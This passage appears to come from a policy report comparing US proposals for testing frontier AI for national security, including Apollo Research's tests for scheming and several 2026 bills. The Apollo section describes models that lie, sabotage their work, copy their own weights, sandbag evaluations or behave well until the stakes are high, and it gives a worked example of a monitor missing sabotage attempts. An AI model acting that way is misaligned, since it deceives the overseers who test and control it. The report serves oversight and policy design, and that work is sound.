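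The talent exchange is the most direct way to share capacity, because a Pentagon tester could spend six months at CAISI. In most of the other joint work, civilians would help defense agencies. For example, NIST was to help the Pentagon improve its AI toolkits, and CAISI was to advise on an assurance standard for the intelligence agencies.

The research program went ahead as AI Forge. NIST's draft evaluation framework and the October 2026 guidance on AI incidents also match recommendations in the plan. The proving ground probably made little progress, since almost a year later Trump was still asking for a plan for an AI test range. It is unclear what became of the hackathon and the talent exchange.

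Soon after the release, policy analysts warned in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* that the plan would "remain aspirational" without funding, staff and clear timelines. They seem to have been largely right, as the clearest success belongs to DARPA, which already had money and staff.

### Apollo Research's tests for scheming

*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) suggests what the new assurance guidance should contain. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, wrote it for the Pentagon, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, NIST and CAISI. The memo focuses on scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend and hides its abilities or aims.

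Apollo Research would test for two properties. One is reliability, which means that a model tends to behave as its developers and users intend. Red teams would check whether the model lies, sabotages its work, tries to copy its own weights or deliberately does badly on a test. Models had already done some of these things in evaluations.

A governable model is one that people can control and, if necessary, switch off. To check for this, testers would use control evaluations, which measure whether the safeguards would limit the damage if the model were scheming undetected.

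Suppose an agent handles 20,000 tasks a month and tries to sabotage 1% of them, and a monitor catches 95% of those attempts. The agent then sabotages 0.05% of its tasks undetected, or ten a month. Halving either the number of attempts or the share the monitor misses would halve the damage. Testers can therefore make progress even if they can't prove that the model never schemes.

The tests would fit into the Pentagon's usual sequence:

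1. Agencies write down in advance what results they expect.
2. Testers examine the model in a controlled environment, as part of developmental testing.
3. They repeat the tests in realistic conditions, beginning with unclassified, low-stakes work and gradually giving the model more responsibility.
4. If the model does something worrying, it goes back to developmental testing.

Until the guidance was ready, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security could write acceptable failure rates into their prototype contracts.

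The gradual rollout should catch ordinary mistakes but is less suited to catching scheming. A model that hides its aims has a reason to behave well until the stakes are high. Control evaluations partly solve this problem because they don't assume testers can recognize a scheming model.

Scheming tests don't depend on a military mission, so CAISI could use them on any frontier model. Deliberate underperformance is of particular concern to CAISI because it would make a dangerous model look harmless. Apollo Research specializes in this field and so naturally considers it important, but that doesn't make its advice wrong. NSPM-11, the 2026 memorandum on AI for national security, requires "controllability", which resembles governability, but it contains no mention of scheming.

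### Shared benchmarks for the Pentagon

The Federation of American Scientists proposed in its 2025 memo on continuous benchmarking that civilian agencies help run the Pentagon's collection of AI benchmarks. CDAO would lead the work with the Defense Innovation Unit and the Chief AI Officers Council, most of whose members come from civilian agencies. The federation suggested adding $10 million to an existing $10 million budget for testing and research.

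Companies would have to take part in benchmarking before they could win a contract, and the Pentagon would keep testing their models after buying them. It would also test people and models together, because testing a model alone can miss problems in how people use it. In a DARPA program on autonomous air combat, for example, expert pilots often overrode the AI too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics.

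Civilian agencies would mainly contribute expertise and help keep the Pentagon from working in isolation. They would get less in return, because many of the benchmarks would cover subjects such as satellite images and rules of engagement. The red-teaming would also be the responsibility of the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, whose main job was to speed up adoption.

### Research centers as outside assessors

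In an October 2026 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu, a fellow there, discusses the NSA's review of commercial models under Executive Order 14409. She wants the Pentagon to hand the testing to federally funded research centers and names four candidates, which are run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), MIT and Carnegie Mellon University.

The NSA and its partners would still write the classified benchmark. A developer would give a research center access to its model, and the center would report whether the model exceeded the threshold, fell short of it, or could not be determined to have done either. The NSA director would then decide. The government already approves cloud services in a similar way, with outside assessors testing them and federal officials accepting or rejecting the risk.

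Liu estimates that this would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. At 15 to 30 evaluations a year, each would eventually cost about $0.7 million to $3.3 million. Her very rough guess is that the work would take 38 to 58 staff-years, less than 1% of the 6,053 that Congress lets the Pentagon assign to its research centers each year.

The centers can't depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the Pentagon. This dependence affected IDA in 2025, when Hegseth gave DOT&E seven days to end its contractor support. A center that kept disagreeing with the NSA might worry about getting its next assignment. Still, a written report by outsiders would make it harder for the director to ignore an inconvenient result.

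Liu's reasons for not choosing CAISI are that its budget may be too small for the number of evaluations and the 30-day deadline, and that the order keeps authority with national security officials. But by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations in under two years, which is already within Liu's range of 15 to 30 a year. The evaluations Liu proposes might be more thorough, but that depends partly on funding, and Congress could give the same funding to CAISI.

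NIST would have a smaller role in her plan. For about $2.5 million, it would write public criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to powerful models. A company would have to show, for example, that it protects critical infrastructure and can keep the model secure. Without such rules, officials could give a commercial advantage to companies they already know.

### Assurance inside the national security agencies

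In the Council on Foreign Relations article on NSPM-11, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, defends testing by the security agencies themselves. He argues that the government now relies on AI that it didn't design and can't replicate, so it needs its own means of checking that AI. These include independent evaluation, standard test methods, a test range, skilled people and computing power. He wants Congress to put the main elements into defense and intelligence legislation and fund them.

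Nguyen's proposal would give the government more testing capacity but wouldn't give civilian overseers a right to use it. In the same article, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, says the memorandum's central credibility problem is the gap between its wording and how people expect officials to carry it out. Internal testing makes that problem worse, because outsiders have to take more on trust.

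### Bills that favor the Commerce Department

The House Science Committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would write CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Later proposals went much further. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework in which NIST would set standards for frontier models, and the government and outside groups would test the models continuously.

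Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports a committee aide's suggestion that tests of whether a model can design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security expertise. The aide also suggested that outside testers might be well suited to studying whether agents deceive their operators or escape from a test environment.

Three more detailed proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain:

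- **The SAFE AI Act** would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. It is so far only a discussion draft. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, who released an outline on 19 November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).
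- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a license before release and rely on independent organizations for the testing.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would also use independent organizations but set no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of these proposals. It would even let CAISI limit how quickly a company's models gain new capabilities. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is a long time in AI.

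*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a mixed design. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would agree on hazard levels for AI, similar to the safety levels health officials set for laboratories that handle germs. Federal examiners would work inside AI companies, much as Pentagon staff already oversee production in weapons factories. Civilian overseers would get the Pentagon's knowledge of threats and a version of one of its inspection methods, without having to use its test facilities.

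None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that don't pass before the new Congress begins in January. Democrats will then be in control, according to Hashim and colleagues, so Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee.

The White House has meanwhile turned to private auditors. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with its Super Intelligence Force to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor may also hesitate to criticize the company that hired it.

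### One release under two designs

Suppose an imaginary company, Northgate, finishes training a model called Kestrel on 1 March. Kestrel is good at hacking. It can also help a beginner with a difficult step in making a chemical weapon, because its filters miss some disguised requests.

Under **Liu's plan**, Northgate volunteers for the review and the Pentagon assigns Kestrel to a research center. The threshold is 25 of 50 hacking tasks, and Kestrel solves 27. With so few tasks, its true success rate on similar ones could be anywhere from about 40% to 67%. Because that range includes the 50% threshold, the center reports on 15 March that the result is undetermined.

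The NSA director decides to treat Kestrel as a covered model anyway. The government gets it for 30 days and the trusted partners get it for three weeks, so the public release can happen around 5 May. The review covers only hacking, so it misses the chemistry problem, though CAISI might find it separately.

Under **the SAFE AI Act**, government evaluators already work at Northgate and test Kestrel before the company's own engineers can use it. If the government's standards cover chemical weapons, the evaluators have a good chance of finding the weak filters. Northgate then repairs them, and the evaluators test again. If they still consider the model unacceptably dangerous, the Commerce Secretary can block its release. But the evaluators may underestimate Kestrel's hacking skills unless the NSA shares its classified tasks with them.

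The other proposals differ in similar ways:

| Proposal | Who leads | Who pays | Who sees the results | If a model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan | Different agencies for different projects | The agencies involved | Depends on the project | No general rule |
| Apollo Research | Defense and intelligence agencies, with guidance from NIST and CAISI | The agency buying the model | Mainly that agency | More developmental testing |
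| Federation of American Scientists, 2025 | CDAO | The Pentagon | CDAO and its partners | The supplier may lose a contract |
| Federation of American Scientists, 2026 | Research centers test, and the NSA director decides | The Pentagon | The Pentagon and the NSA | The government asks for early access |
| Council on Foreign Relations (Nguyen) | National security agencies | Congress, through defense and intelligence bills | Mainly those agencies | The agency can stop using it |
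| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Department | Presumably the Commerce Department | Commerce Department | The secretary can block its release |

In this table, only the SAFE AI Act could keep a dangerous model from the public. The Pentagon can refuse to buy a model that fails its tests, but the developer can still sell it to everyone else.

### Separate testers or shared ones

The best argument for a separate civilian testing capacity is that civilian overseers can lose access to a borrowed one. If CAISI had relied on DOT&E's staff in 2025, it could have lost half of them through a decision unrelated to CAISI. In a war, defense testers would rightly put military work first. A civilian office with its own staff could also choose its own questions and avoid the secrecy and conflicts of interest that come with relying on the NSA.

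UK AISI has shown that a civilian body can run its own ranges with advice from an intelligence agency. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists proposes a civilian version of the Pentagon's research centers. This federally funded center would sit under the Commerce Department and would measure and evaluate AI models. It could hire more flexibly than a government office, and the Pentagon couldn't cancel its work.

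The usual reply is that the country doesn't have enough cleared experts and secure facilities for two systems. Few people with a security clearance understand both language models and how real weapons programs fail. If there were 60 such people and two centers each needed 40, at least one center would be understaffed. Competition for them may increase, because NSPM-11 also calls for a reserve of outside AI experts to help with national security. Secure computers that can run a frontier model are scarce too, and a new laboratory might need years to build them and get its staff cleared.

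This argument counts strongly against duplicating classified testing but only weakly against expanding unclassified testing. CAISI's own staff, for example, found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent, apparently without classified help.

Even for classified tests, a shortage of experts justifies lending them to civilian overseers rather than putting the Pentagon in charge. If CAISI needed classified help with ten evaluations a year, and each took two experts six weeks, the work would total 120 person-weeks, or between two and three full-time people. Defense agencies could arrange the loans through the TRAINS task force, which already brings them together with CAISI. Congress would need to guarantee the experts' time in law so that an agency couldn't recall them halfway through a test.
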